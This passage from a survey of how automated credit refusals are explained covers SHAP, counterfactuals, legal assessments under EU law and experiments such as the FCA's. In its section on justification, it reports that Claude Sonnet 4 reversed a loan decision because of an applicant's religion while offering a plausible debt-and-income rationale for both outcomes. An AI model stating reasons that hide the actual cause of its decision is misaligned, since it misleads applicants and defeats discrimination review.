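SHAP needs a more technical card. Günther and colleagues designed theirs for a doctor who wants to understand a model's prediction of heart disease. For one patient, a standard plot of SHAP values from similar patients seemed to show that the predicted risk rose with age. But when the researchers changed only the patient's age in the data, the predicted risk fell as age rose. The two results can differ because the SHAP values of other features can also change with age. The card adds two dotted lines showing the largest and smallest effects of changing age among the 50 most similar patients.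 If the lines are far apart, the doctor should not read the plot as a guide to the prediction. The lines are based on patients the researchers checked, so they are not guaranteed to hold for a new patient. The plot is a good guide only if SHAP values are also stable among similar patients and the effects of the features roughly add together.

Günther and colleagues have not tested the cards on loan applicants or doctors and leave user studies to future work. They cite a 2024 experiment in which people found counterfactuals easier to understand when they were stated as ranges rather than single values, which is encouraging for one part of the card. But even the simple loan card contains several conditions, and nobody yet knows whether an applicant would remember the one about the checking account a year later.

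## Legal experts on whether current methods can comply

Explanation cards are still only a proposal, so a bank that has to answer an applicant today will probably use an established method such as SHAP or a counterfactual program. Its lawyers will want to know whether the result satisfies the law. Researchers have studied this question by showing explanations to legal experts and by scoring the methods against the text of the AI Act. They have not shown that any method complies, and some legal scholars think a description of the model is the wrong thing to ask for.

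### A credit refusal before nine experts

In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked legal experts to judge explanations of a refused loan. They contacted about thirty specialists in the GDPR and automated decisions through their professional network. Nine completed a questionnaire, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews of about half an hour each. Most participants were academics.

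In the questionnaire, each expert acted as a bank's in-house legal adviser. The bank's model, a random forest trained on data from southern Germany, had refused two customers. It had correctly classed one as high-risk and misclassified the other. The experts had to say whether the bank's explanations would let an average customer understand the decision, check that it was lawful and fair, and contest it.

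For each refusal, the researchers showed every expert a SHAP plot of the features that mattered most to the model across all customers, along with two of three explanations of the individual decision, assigned at random. The first of the three was a pair of SHAP plots for that customer. The second was a table from DiCE, the counterfactual program, with two altered applications that the model would have approved. The third, from a method called LORE, was a pair of if-then rules, one that the customer's data had met and one that would have led to approval. A short text accompanied each explanation.

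The general SHAP plot did worst. The experts complained that it contained nothing about the customer's own case, and one said they would need extra training to interpret it. Another suspected it was misleading because it seemed to suggest that a customer could improve her chances by moving money from a savings account to a current account.

The experts' opinions of the individual SHAP plots ranged from "somewhat useful" to "too difficult for me". Some found the graphics confusing and thought a few sentences of plain text would be better for ordinary customers. These experts worked on explanation rights, and one who had trouble with the material mentioned having read a paper or two on the subject. Part of the difficulty may come from the charts, though, since a bank could put the same numbers into a sentence.

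Most of the experts thought that an average consumer would not understand DiCE's table, but a small majority thought that a customer could use it to contest the decision. One pointed out that customers could check whether the bank had entered their data correctly. Another thought the table would please customers by showing them how to improve their creditworthiness, but could not see how it would help anyone assess the risk of discrimination. One expert found LORE's rules clearer than the other explanations, while another found them hardly helpful. Only six experts assessed DiCE and four assessed LORE, so one expert changing their mind could turn a majority into a tie.

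State and colleagues could not conclude that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The experts tended to judge compliance by whether a customer could use the explanation to exercise her rights. The CJEU later reasoned in much the same way in the Dun & Bradstreet case. Most experts did not think the explanations threatened the bank's trade secrets, although some interviewees saw conflicts of interest between the bank and its customers.

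The experts' answers were almost the same whether or not the model had been right about the customer. This is sensible as a legal standard, because a bank does not know which refusals are mistaken when it writes the letters. But it means the study cannot show whether an explanation helps anyone notice a mistake. The researchers also acknowledge that they asked some leading questions and told the experts to assume that the bank's explanations were truthful. The experts found the explanations inadequate even under these rather favourable conditions.

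### Contesting a decision without understanding it

The experts were evenly split on whether the individual SHAP plots would let a customer contest the refusal. Those who said yes did not necessarily think she would understand the plots. One expert answered that customers would know where to inquire further, and that "they can contest the decision even if they do not understand the explanation".

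An explanation can help someone find an error even if they misunderstand it. Suppose Ben receives a plot with the number −12.5 beside the word "debts" and misreads it. He can still call the bank to ask which debts it counted, and he might learn that €6,000 of them belong to somebody else.

This works only if the plot draws attention to the entry that is wrong. Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP twice on a single German refusal, and the two runs had no top feature in common, so the applicant would have checked entirely different parts of her file depending on which result she saw.

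The remark is also true legally. The GDPR does not make the right to contest depend on understanding, and under the Consumer Credit Directive a consumer can request a review without first identifying a fault. As a lawyer, one interviewee cared mainly about whether there was an efficient procedure, however hard the rules were to understand. A customer might get further with a competent person on the telephone than with any plot. But a customer who asks for a review without knowing what is wrong must rely on the reviewer to find it. If Ana did this, the reviewer would see two missed payments in her file and probably confirm the refusal, since nothing in the file shows that the credit card was never hers.

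The experts were more doubtful about using the explanations to check whether a decision was lawful and fair. Most considered both DiCE and the individual SHAP plots inadequate for this. A customer needs only one fact about herself to find a wrong debt on her file, but to check for discrimination she needs to know how the bank treats other people.

Many of the experts' suggestions were about presentation. They wanted text and plots together, in very plain language, and one proposed starting with a simple explanation and letting customers click for more. State and colleagues warn against prescribing one format for every case, because a single format might end up like cookie pop-ups, which were supposed to give people control over their privacy but often nudge them into consenting.

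### Scoring methods against the AI Act

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, compared the methods with the law without showing explanations to anybody. They went through 30 recent surveys, which covered more than 100 explanation methods between them, and selected the ten that appeared in at least ten surveys. They then rated each method on seven properties:

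| Group | Property |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Includes only features that influenced the output |
| Faithfulness | Leaves out no feature that influenced the output |
| Faithfulness | Covers the model's full reasoning |
| Robustness | Gives similar explanations for similar cases |
| Robustness | Is hard to manipulate |
| Complexity | Is brief |
| Complexity | Is detailed |

The legal expert among the three coded which of these properties each duty in the AI Act requires. Under this coding, an explanation given under Article 86 must include only real influences, leave none out, be stable and be brief. Resistance to manipulation is partially required. The explanation does not have to be detailed or cover the model's full reasoning. It must also explain an individual decision after it has been made, which ruled out one of the ten methods, a chart of a feature's average effect. The coding is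 a reasonable interpretation of "main elements of the decision", but Article 86 does not mention any of the seven properties.

The researchers rated every method from 1 to 5 on each property. They asked ChatGPT for initial ratings, then reviewed the literature and ended up changing all of them. To turn the ratings into a score for one group of properties, they used a weighted average:

w = Σ (λₛ × ratingₛ / 5) / Σ λₛ

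The sum runs over the properties s that the law requires. The weight λₛ is 1 for a mandatory property, 0.75 for one that is merely preferable and 0.5 for a partial requirement. SHAP has a 4 for both robustness properties, so under Article 86 its robustness score is (1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8) / 1.5 = 0.8. The overall score is the plain average of the three groups. The published ratings give these results for four of the methods (RuleSHAP uses SHAP values to extract a set of rules from a model):

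| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

SHAP also came first for the information that providers owe deployers and for the technical documentation that providers must draw up.

These rankings depend partly on the researchers' own judgement. Sovrano and colleagues raised and lowered the legal weights by up to 0.2, and the order of the methods stayed the same, but they did not vary the ratings from 1 to 5, which matter more. They gave SHAP a 4 for stability, which looks generous given the two contradictory runs on the German refusal. If SHAP had received a 1, like DiCE, its overall score would have been 0.67 and Anchors would have narrowly overtaken it. DiCE got its 1 because its counterfactuals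 change from run to run, but a bank can prevent this by fixing the program's random numbers. If that earned DiCE a 4, it would tie with SHAP at 0.80. SHAP's perfect rating for faithfulness, as the researchers note, applies to exact Shapley values, and most software only estimates them.

SHAP came first in this comparison, even though the legal experts in the other study struggled with its plots. The two findings are compatible because Sovrano and colleagues rated the information that a method extracts from a model, not how an organisation presents it. They left out presentation because they think the law is usually concerned with content and a reasonable level of clarity. Among the properties they require for Article 86, only brevity has much to do with the reader, and a brief explanation, such as Ben's two Shapley shares, can still be obscure. None of the seven properties corresponds to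 what Günther and colleagues call informativeness, which is whether an explanation rules out anything about how the model treats other people.

The researchers say that a high score does not prove compliance and is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of the other nine methods. They suggest using SHAP for the analysis and also giving the reader a counterfactual or a few rules. That may well be good practice, but the reader would then be getting an explanation from one of the lower-scoring methods, and the bank could not cite SHAP's score in its defence.

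The result of a comparison also depends on which methods it includes. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) considers which methods would suit AI systems that assist courts, where explanations have to be comprehensible and open to challenge. It favours methods that set out arguments for and against a conclusion, none of which were among the ten that Sovrano and colleagues scored. That these methods suit courts better is still a hypothesis, but a lawyer would probably find such an explanation more familiar than a bar chart.

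### Whether the law needs a justification

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, objects to giving consumers technical explanations at all. He distinguishes how somebody reaches a decision from how they justify it. A judge has to give legally sound reasons for a judgment, but nobody expects her to describe the brain activity or stray thoughts that preceded it. If she relies on an expert witness, she cannot simply write that the expert has decided the case. Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score is in the same position.

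In his view, a proper justification connects the facts of the case to the relevant law and contract terms in an argument that the customer or a supervisor can follow. Technical explanations don't do this. At worst, he argues, they create a "regulatory fiction" in which the bank formally complies but the customer learns nothing she can act on.

The difference between explaining a decision and justifying it matters most when the model uses information it shouldn't. Researchers have experimented with credit scores based on people's social networks. Suppose a model deducts points from an applicant because her friends have unpaid debts. A perfectly faithful SHAP value would show her how many points she lost because of her friends, but not whether the bank was entitled to consider them. The Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to assess creditworthiness using relevant and accurate information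 about the consumer's own income, expenses and other financial circumstances. A bank that had to justify its decision would have to explain how other people's debts fit that description, and it would probably fail.

A duty to justify would also help Ana, because a letter that had to begin with the facts of her case would presumably mention the two missed payments. Two of the experts State and colleagues interviewed also wanted justifications. One complained that most of the explanations lack the arguments a person would want to make.

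Górski's reading of the current law is less secure. He points out that the Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to explain the significance and effects of automated processing as well as its logic, and infers that explaining the model cannot be enough. But a bank could reply that these words only oblige it to say how much the score counted towards the decision. European data protection authorities give him somewhat better support, because their guidelines recommend explaining why the categories of data are relevant, which requires giving reasons. However, they recommend this only as good practice.

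The main danger is that a bank could write an excellent justification that has nothing to do with why it refused the loan. This is less of a problem with judges, because a higher court can overturn a judgment if the stated reasons are bad, but most loan applicants have no equivalent. A discrimination case also depends on the actual cause of the decision. When a sentence about an applicant's religion reversed Claude Sonnet 4's decision on a loan, the model gave a respectable argument about debt and income for both decisions.

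Górski says that language models could in principle write the justifications, using the data in the case and the output of technical explanation methods. He is aware that they make things up and is working on adding logical rules that capture what experts know about credit scoring. Such rules might catch a false statement but would not necessarily catch a letter that is accurate but omits the deciding factor. Such a letter would not meet the CJEU's requirement to explain the principles "actually applied", and would break the American rule against leaving out a principal reason. A justification is therefore better used alongside a faithful explanation than in place of one.

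*An Uninterpretable Right* (2025), a conference paper that discusses the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, is more pessimistic. It argues that a legal explanation requires understandable causes for a decision and reasons why it was right, and that most machine-learning systems cannot meaningfully provide either. On this view, explanations may be useful for auditing a system, but the law should not base accountability on them.

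The legal duty falls on the bank, whose staff chose the model, the data and the cut-off. A statistical model cannot justify anything, but the staff can say why missed payments should count against an applicant, even if they cannot say why the model deducts 15 points rather than 5 for a combination of features. If nobody at the bank can give a reason for using a feature, the applicant can contest its use.

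### Which errors a counterfactual can expose

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, the philosophers Alice Huang and Thomas Grote examine whether counterfactuals, the form of explanation the CJEU suggested, give people a basis for demanding that an organisation revoke a decision. They require a counterfactual to show a serious possibility of error, enough to start a review, but not to prove the person right. Whether it can meet this standard depends on what went wrong.

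The right counterfactual can be powerful evidence of discrimination. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a man with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected for low-skilled service jobs after personality tests. To build a case, he would have to know that a better test result would have got him an interview, and show that his illness had lowered the result and had no bearing on the work. Behm could show this because he had reports from earlier jobs. An applicant without such reports might be unable to use the same counterfactual.

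A model can also be accurate in general and wrong about one person. In an invented example, a hospital's model predicts that a man called Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual is that his risk would not be high if he weren't vegan. This pattern makes sense because vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. The counterfactual gives him a strong argument that the model is wrong about him, if he knows enough about iron, anaemia and his own condition to see it.

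Counterfactuals are least suited to the common problem of wrong data, since the letter may not mention the incorrect entry. Huang and Grote recommend a much simpler solution, in which the bank shows applicants the data it holds, asks whether they are correct and reruns the model if they aren't.

A counterfactual is easy to read, but it is hard to know in advance which one a person needs, and the organisation may prefer not to supply it. Huang and Grote argue that a rejected applicant should be free to rely on any counterfactual that is true of the model, including one the organisation's program would not have selected. If a man would have got a job with one more year of experience, and would also have got it if he had been white, he should be able to complain about the role of his race even if the program ranks the extra year as a smaller change.

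### Several questions instead of one letter

Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, so the organisation would no longer control which counterfactuals they see. Behm could ask what would have happened if he had had a better personality test result, and then if he had been of a different race.

Ben's case shows what this could add to a right of access to data. The bank wrote to him that he would have got the loan with a monthly income of €2,176. Suppose he also obtains a copy of his data and finds that €6,000 of the €15,000 in recorded debts is not his. He now knows about the error, but not whether it changed the decision. He enters his real income and debts of €9,000 into the model and gets a score of 60, above the cut-off of 58. He can then tell the bank that it would have approved him if his file had been correct. He needed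 only one query, but he had to see his data first to know what to enter.

Many people would not know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with an unexplained headache who doesn't know which facts about her life are relevant. A good doctor would ask the right questions, and they suggest that a case worker with legal, statistical and specialist knowledge could do the same for someone contesting a decision. This would cost money. The number of questions would also have to be limited, because unlimited questions would let people reconstruct the model or infer private information about others. People who learn how a model works can also adjust their applications to suit it, which may be easier for those who are already well off. Huang and Grote base the proposal on reasoning about cases and present it as one possible form of support. They do not claim that the law already requires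 it.

Their modest standard of evidence also supports using partial explanations. If an explanation only has to show that something may be wrong, it can be useful without describing the model or being informative in Günther and colleagues' sense. The single line listing Ana's two missed payments is enough for her to complain. Where she can get a review just by asking, she can still use that line to tell the reviewer which entry to check.

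However, a partial explanation can persuade people that they have nothing to contest. If the letter mentions only Ben's income and that figure is right, he may give up, whereas without any explanation he might have asked for his whole file. A bank could cheaply reduce this risk by enclosing the data it used with every refusal and stating that the letter does not list every reason. This would help with ordinary errors without Ben or the bank having to understand the model any better, though it would not expose discrimination.

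### Explaining the model to a regulator

Perhaps the model should be explained to someone better equipped than the applicant to examine it, such as a regulator. A regulator can employ statisticians, demand data on thousands of applicants and compare how a lender treats different groups, while an applicant has only her own letter and no reason to collect other people's. Grote and a colleague argued in 2025 that independent institutions should establish whether models are safe, because laypeople are unlikely to have the statistical and specialist knowledge to interpret explanations correctly.

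In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) make the economic case for explaining models to regulators. In their mathematical model, a lender builds a complex scoring system, and a regulator whose aims differ somewhat from the lender's oversees it. The regulator cannot take in the whole system, so it sees only a simple summary based on a few variables. It can either restrict the lender to scoring systems simple enough to read in full, or allow complex ones as long as the summary meets its conditions.

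They prove that a ban on complex models makes sense only if the interests of the two sides diverge widely or a simple model predicts nearly as well. Otherwise the regulator does better with a summary of the model. Many explanation tools are designed to describe a model's average behaviour as fully as possible, but a regulator worried about discrimination should ask for the variables most closely related to differences between groups.

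They tested this on American credit records, using a model with more than 500 features that they had trained on over 200,000 borrowers. Left to itself, the lender approved non-minority applicants more often than minority applicants. The regulator's choice of rule changed the gap considerably:

| Rule for the lender | Gap in approval rates |
|---|---|
| No restriction | 4.5 percentage points |
| Only a very simple model | About 3.5 points |
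| Complex model, with conditions on a general summary | 0.9 points |
| Complex model, with conditions on a summary aimed at group differences | Close to zero |

The simple model was also much worse at predicting who would repay. These results are strong evidence that an explanation can be useful to a regulator even if it would mean nothing to a borrower. They are weaker evidence against interpretable models in general, because the simple model was a linear regression on a few variables. Kruschel and colleagues found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability with more flexible additive models. The economists' theory allows a regulator to require a readable model when it predicts almost as well as a complex one.

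But closing the gap between groups does not correct errors in anyone's file. A regulator with full access to the bank's model and data would find two missed payments recorded against Ana and see that the model had treated them the same way as everyone else's, but only Ana knows that the payments are not hers. Huang and Grote object more broadly that if everything were left to institutions, people would lose the ability to act on their own behalf.

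Regulators also have to be willing to act, and the American consumer bureau, for one, has withdrawn its guidance on explaining complex credit models.

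## Experiments on spotting a wrong decision

Ana needs an explanation that helps her notice the two missed payments that are not hers. Researchers can test whether explanations do this by showing people a mix of right and wrong decisions with explanations, and counting how often they challenge the wrong ones and accept the right ones. The test needs right decisions too, because a person who challenged everything would catch every mistake. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) also measures the success of contestation by whether recipients can challenge a decision, rather than whether they understand it.

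In February 2025 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published a large experiment of this kind, *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025). The researchers randomly assigned 8,860 British adults from an online panel to one of four kinds of explanation for credit card decisions. Four of the six researchers worked at the FCA, but the paper gives their own views and sets no expectations for lenders.

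### Five applications for a credit card

Each participant judged five applications in random order. Each time, they imagined being the applicant and read a profile they were to treat as true. They then read a message from the lender with the decision and an explanation. According to the message, an algorithm had helped staff find risky applications, and the applicant could challenge the decision by giving a valid reason. Participants accepted the decision, challenged it or answered that they didn't know, and then chose a reason from a list. The researchers warned them that the algorithm could make errors and paid them for every correct answer.

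The algorithm was a small decision tree. The researchers built it from real credit files to predict whether somebody would miss a payment in the next 12 months, and then designed these applications around it:

| Application | Main facts | Decision | Researchers' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound applicant | No debt collection accounts or late payments, income £40,000 | Accepted | Right |
| Risky applicant | Four debt collection accounts, 96% of credit limit in use, income £21,117 | Rejected | Right |
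| Wrong data | One debt collection account in the lender's data, none in the profile | Rejected | Wrong |
| Over-reliance on one feature | One debt collection account, no late payments, income £180,000 | Rejected | Wrong |
| Ignored feature | One late payment, 80% of credit limit in use, income £280,000 | Rejected | Wrong |

The application with wrong data closely resembles Ana's. Participants could spot the error by comparing two numbers on the screen. The data in the last two applications were all correct. The tree rejected the applicant earning £180,000 solely because of one debt collection account. For the applicant earning £280,000, it used four features, but not income. Participants had to decide for themselves that these results were unreasonable.

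### Four kinds of explanation

All four explanations were tables in simple language. The *data-only* explanation listed the six features available to the algorithm and gave, for each one, the applicant's value, the average for past applicants and the source of the information. It did not show which features affected the decision or how.

The *features* explanation listed only the features the tree had used for this applicant. It showed how important each one was and whether it had raised or lowered the chance of approval. The *combined* explanation added averages and sources for those same features. The *rule* explanation was the combined one plus the exact rule behind the decision. For the applicant earning £180,000, the rule was to reject anyone with more than 0.5 debt collection accounts, which means one or more.

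The rule explanation is close to what Rudin recommends. It came from an interpretable model, so it was completely faithful, and for most of the applications it was one short sentence.

### More detail, fewer mistakes caught

The table gives the percentage for the data-only group and, for the other three groups, the difference from that figure in percentage points. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

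| Measure | Data only | Features | Combined | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five applications judged correctly, on average | 82% | −3* | −4* | −7* |
| Accepted the right acceptance | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Accepted the right rejection | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Challenged the wrong data | 92% | +2* | +2* | 0 |
| Challenged the over-reliance | 77% | −6* | −6* | −18* |
| Challenged the ignored feature | 51% | −11* | −15* | −20* |
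| Knew the algorithm's role | 46% | −5* | −1 | −12* |
| Knew which way a feature counted | 86% | +2* | +1 | +1 |
| Knew which feature mattered most | 67% | +18* | +16* | +18* |
| Found the information sufficient | 62% | +12* | +13* | +16* |
| Felt confident about disagreeing | 72% | +6* | +4* | +4* |

The kind of explanation made no measurable difference when the decision was right. When the decision tree did not use a relevant feature, about half of the data-only group challenged its decision, but fewer than a third of the rule group did.

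The rule accounts for only part of that 20-point gap, because the rule group's table also differed from the data-only table in other ways. The fairest test of the rule compares the rule group with the combined group, which saw the same information without the rule. Adding the rule reduced the share of participants who challenged the over-reliance from 71% to 59%, the ignored feature from 36% to 31%, and the wrong data from 95% to 93%. All three drops are statistically significant, but only the first is large.

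### Where more detail helped

The features and combined explanations helped people catch the wrong data. The gain was only 2 points, but 92% of the data-only group already challenged the decision, which left little room for improvement.

The benefit is larger when the participants' reasons are counted. The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) reports how many of the people who rightly challenged a decision also chose the right reason. When the data was wrong, 69% of the challengers in the data-only group did, compared with 78% to 80% in the other groups. Multiplying these shares by the shares who challenged the decision shows that about 64% of the data-only group both challenged it and correctly blamed the data, compared with about 75% of the features group. The reason matters because the lender's message promised to reconsider only if the applicant gave a valid one. On this evidence,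 Ana would be better off with a short list of what counted against her than with a table of everything on file.

The same calculation gives the opposite result for the applicant whose income the tree ignored. About 31% of the data-only group challenged the decision for the right reason, compared with only 14% of the rule group. In the over-reliance case, where the tree used only debt collection accounts, hardly anyone chose the reason the researchers had in mind. Most chose the option that the algorithm was not considering something important. The researchers attribute this to the two reasons being similar, which seems fair, since such a tree also ignores income.

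Participants then answered three comprehension questions about the risky applicant, whom the algorithm had rightly rejected. In one, they had to identify the change most likely to get the application accepted. The answer was a below-average number of debt collection accounts, and the three groups whose explanations ranked the features did much better. Another question tested whether people knew which way a feature affected the result, and most people in every group got it right. The feature in that question is annual income in the annex, but debt collection accounts in the main paper's description.

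The remaining question asked how the lender made its decisions. The official answer was that the algorithm compares the applicant with similar people and flags risky cases for manual review. Only 46% of the data-only group and 34% of the rule group chose it. The question itself may partly explain the rule group's low score. The rule they had read ended with an instruction to reject the application and didn't compare the applicant with anybody. Someone who understood the rule perfectly could reasonably have chosen another answer, such as that the algorithm looks only at the applicant's profile and decides automatically.

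Even so, the experiment distinguishes fairly clearly between objective understanding and being able to contest a decision. People who saw the rule were much better at identifying the most important feature, but much worse at noticing when the algorithm had given it too much weight.

### Why a rule might hide a mistake

One of Belton and colleagues' two hypotheses, the *salience of errors*, is that mistakes are harder to spot when there is more to read. This fits the case where the data was wrong. The data-only table had six rows, while the others had just the one containing the false debt collection account. The researchers point out that the advantage might reverse with a model that used more features, because the combined table has more columns.

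Their other hypothesis, about *confirmatory information*, is that people who see how an algorithm reached its decision may check whether it followed its own logic but forget to ask whether the logic was good. One debt collection account is more than 0.5, so the rejection follows from the rule, and a participant who had verified this might have felt there was nothing left to check.

The amount of reading cannot explain why people missed the faulty logic, because in the over-reliance case the features group had one row to read instead of six and still did worse. Confirmatory information is a better explanation, and the separate effect of adding the rule supports it. But the way the tables treated income may also have mattered. The data-only table put the applicant's income of £180,000 beside an average of £43,166, while the other tables left income out. Everyone could see the income in the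 profile, but only the data-only group saw it next to a figure that made it look very large. This might account for much of the gap between the data-only group and the combined group, but not for the further drop when the researchers added the rule, since neither table in that comparison included income. The researchers acknowledge that they did not design the experiment to find out why people missed mistakes.

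### Feeling confident and being right

The rule group judged the fewest decisions correctly, yet more of its members found the information sufficient than in any other group. A lender that chose between these letters by asking customers whether they had been told enough would therefore pick the one that most hindered them from noticing faulty logic. Asking whether the information was helpful would hardly distinguish the letters, because more than 90% of every group said it was. Belton and colleagues conclude that firms should test what people do with an explanation as well as what they think of it. This is relevant to the testing that the FCA's Consumer Duty already requires where appropriate.

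The result on confidence is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Participants were asked how confident they would feel about disagreeing with a decision if they thought it was wrong, but the summary describes them as more confident in their ability to judge the algorithm's decisions. Someone could be willing to argue with a bank and still fail to see that its decision was wrong. The figures also compare groups, so they do not show that the most confident individuals missed the most errors. The 16-point rise in the share who found the information sufficient is better evidence that perceived understanding can improve while performance gets worse.

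### How much the FCA experiment can settle

The ranking of the four explanations depends on the mix of mistakes. Two of the three wrong decisions involved bad logic, and the average gives each application equal weight. If most of a lender's mistakes were wrong entries in credit files, the features explanation would probably rank first.

Participants could objectively verify only one of the three mistakes, the wrong data. The researchers classed the other two rejections as wrong because they conflicted with the researchers' own predictions of who would miss a payment. The applicant with an income of £280,000 was imaginary, so no later payments could show whether the rejection was wrong. This applicant had paid late once, was using 80% of a £2,000 credit limit and had paid off only 2% of the credit. A cautious loan officer might well refuse somebody like that, so the 49% of the data-only group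 who did not challenge the decision were not obviously wrong. In this case, the experiment partly measures agreement with the researchers.

The setting was also artificial. Participants had the true data on the screen, knew that the algorithm could make mistakes, and risked only the payment for one answer by clicking "challenge". A real loan applicant has to rely on her memory and her own records, and may assume that the bank is right. But she also knows her own finances better than a stranger's profile, and she wants the loan.

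The data-only explanation may have done so well partly because there were only six features to list. The decision tree used at most four features for any applicant. With hundreds of features, a complete list would be unreadable, and the exact rule might not fit in a letter.

No group judged the decisions without an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether any of the four explanations was better than none. The researchers thought that asking people to do this would not be very informative, but participants would still have had the profile and the decision, which is enough to question why somebody earning £280,000 was refused a credit card.

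### Bathrooms in New York

An earlier series of experiments did include people who saw a model's output with no explanation. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018, final version 2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked 3,800 Americans to estimate what apartments in Manhattan had sold for. Nearly all of them had help from a model. Some could see its formula, while others saw only its predicted price. The predictions were the same either way, so any difference in people's answers had to come from seeing the formula.

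The simpler version of the formula used two features. It started from a fixed amount and added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, which worked well for ordinary apartments. The researchers also invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model's price for it was far too high because the two extra bathrooms alone added $700,000. People who saw the formula corrected this price less than people who did not, even though the simple formula made them better at predicting the model's output. A second experiment, with prices closer to the American average, had the same result.

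Another unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, was real, so the researchers could compare people's estimates with its sale price. People with no model came closest, those with a model they couldn't see inside did worse, and those who saw the model's formula did worst. For ordinary apartments, people with a model did better than people without one. An aid that helps people judge ordinary cases can therefore make unusual ones harder to judge, and somebody challenging a decision is likely to need help with an unusual case.

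Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found two ways to keep the formula from making people worse at correcting the model's mistakes. In their third experiment, people estimated every price before they heard about the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected its mistakes as well as anyone else. In the fourth, some participants saw a message in red warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. As before, seeing the formula made people worse at correcting the model if they got no warning, but it made no significant difference among those who did.

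They suggest that the formula overloaded people with information. "Overloaded" seems a strong word, because the formula in the fourth experiment contained only three numbers and some arithmetic. The formula may simply have drawn people's attention away from the apartment. This would also fit the FCA experiment, in which one added sentence made people less likely to object.

Both changes could be adapted for a refusal letter without requiring Ana to understand the model, though nobody in these experiments tried such a letter. The bank could ask her how many payments she had missed in the past year before showing her its data. Or it could list the two missed payments with a note asking her to check that the account is hers.

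These experiments provide less evidence about confidence. In the first, people who saw the simple formula rated their confidence in the model's predictions a quarter of a point higher, on a five-point scale, than people given a hidden model with eight features. But they did not follow the predictions any more closely, and the difference in confidence was not significant in the second experiment.

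### Recruiters and loan officers

Several newer experiments give people the job of making the decision, so they bear only indirectly on applicants. Their results conflict.

In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (2026), Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues asked 218 people to assess six job applicants. Each participant saw the applicants' CVs and an algorithm's suitability score for each applicant. Three scores were accurate, and the other three were 40% too low. Half of the participants also received explanations of the scores. When the scores were accurate, the explanations made little difference. When the scores were too low, participants who received explanations gave assessments closer to the wrong scores. The researchers had expected explanations to help people notice when a score did not match the CV, but the explanations seem to have made the wrong scores more persuasive.

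Field experiments with lenders found the opposite. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), a researcher describes an experiment in which people evaluated loan applications together with an algorithm. Evaluators who could see the main factors behind its recommendation were better at noticing when those factors did not fit together. They did not overrule the algorithm much more often, but they were better at choosing when to do so. *The Power of Disagreement*, apparently about the same experiment, describes four versions of the task, with limited or rich information about the applicant and with or without explanations.

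Lu and Zhang, in *1 + 1 > 2?*, report a field experiment with a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators made significantly better decisions when they had both a large amount of information and the machine's explanations, and the combination also reduced gender bias. This is hard to reconcile with a general rule that more information makes people worse at catching mistakes. Experience may explain the difference, because people who evaluate many loans can learn what a normal case looks like, which an applicant with one letter cannot do. The evaluators also used the explanations to judge strangers, whereas an applicant can compare an explanation with what she knows about herself.

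People can also object to a model's logic when an explanation reveals something they find offensive. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers for real loans of $10,000. They were more likely to overrule the AI when explanations showed that it had penalised borrowers for being female or non-White. If confirmatory information was the problem in the FCA experiment, it evidently does not always stop people from questioning a model's rules. Rejecting somebody over one old debt may seem normal for a bank.

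When participants' bonuses depended on repayment, they wanted the AI's predictions but avoided the explanations. In a secondary experiment, participants undervalued explanations even when these improved their accuracy. This is roughly the reverse of the FCA experiment, where people were more satisfied with explanations that made them less accurate. People's opinions of an explanation are evidently a poor guide to how much it helps them.

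Some participants may barely read the explanations. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that its researchers assumed participants would read every explanation in detail, but found from the data that they did not. An explanation can hardly help someone who skips it, so average results may understate how much explanations help careful readers. Paying people for correct answers, as Belton and colleagues did, probably reduces the problem. An applicant who needs the money also has a stronger reason to read than most people in an online panel.

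A successful challenge also takes more than noticing a mistake. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that common methods, including counterfactuals and LIME, can show somebody that a model behaves oddly around her case without giving her sufficient grounds to overturn the decision. The applicant earning £280,000 would have this difficulty. If he complained that the lender had ignored his income, the lender could reply that people who run up their cards and pay late are a bad risk at any income. By contrast, the applicant with the false debt collection account could ask the lender for evidence of the debt.

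## Studies of what people infer from an explanation

An applicant may accept a refusal because the explanation convinced her or because she misread it, so experiments that count challenges, such as the Financial Conduct Authority's, reveal little about how people read an explanation. Two other designs examine this more directly. In a *prediction task*, people see how a model decided some cases, usually with explanations, and then predict its output for new ones. In a *think-aloud session*, people say what they make of an explanation as they read it, and researchers compare this with what the explanation can support.

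The CJEU suggested using counterfactuals to explain credit scores, but researchers who develop methods for producing them rarely check whether people understand them. Only 7% of papers proposing such methods include any test with users, according to a 2023 count cited in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026).

### How often researchers measure understanding

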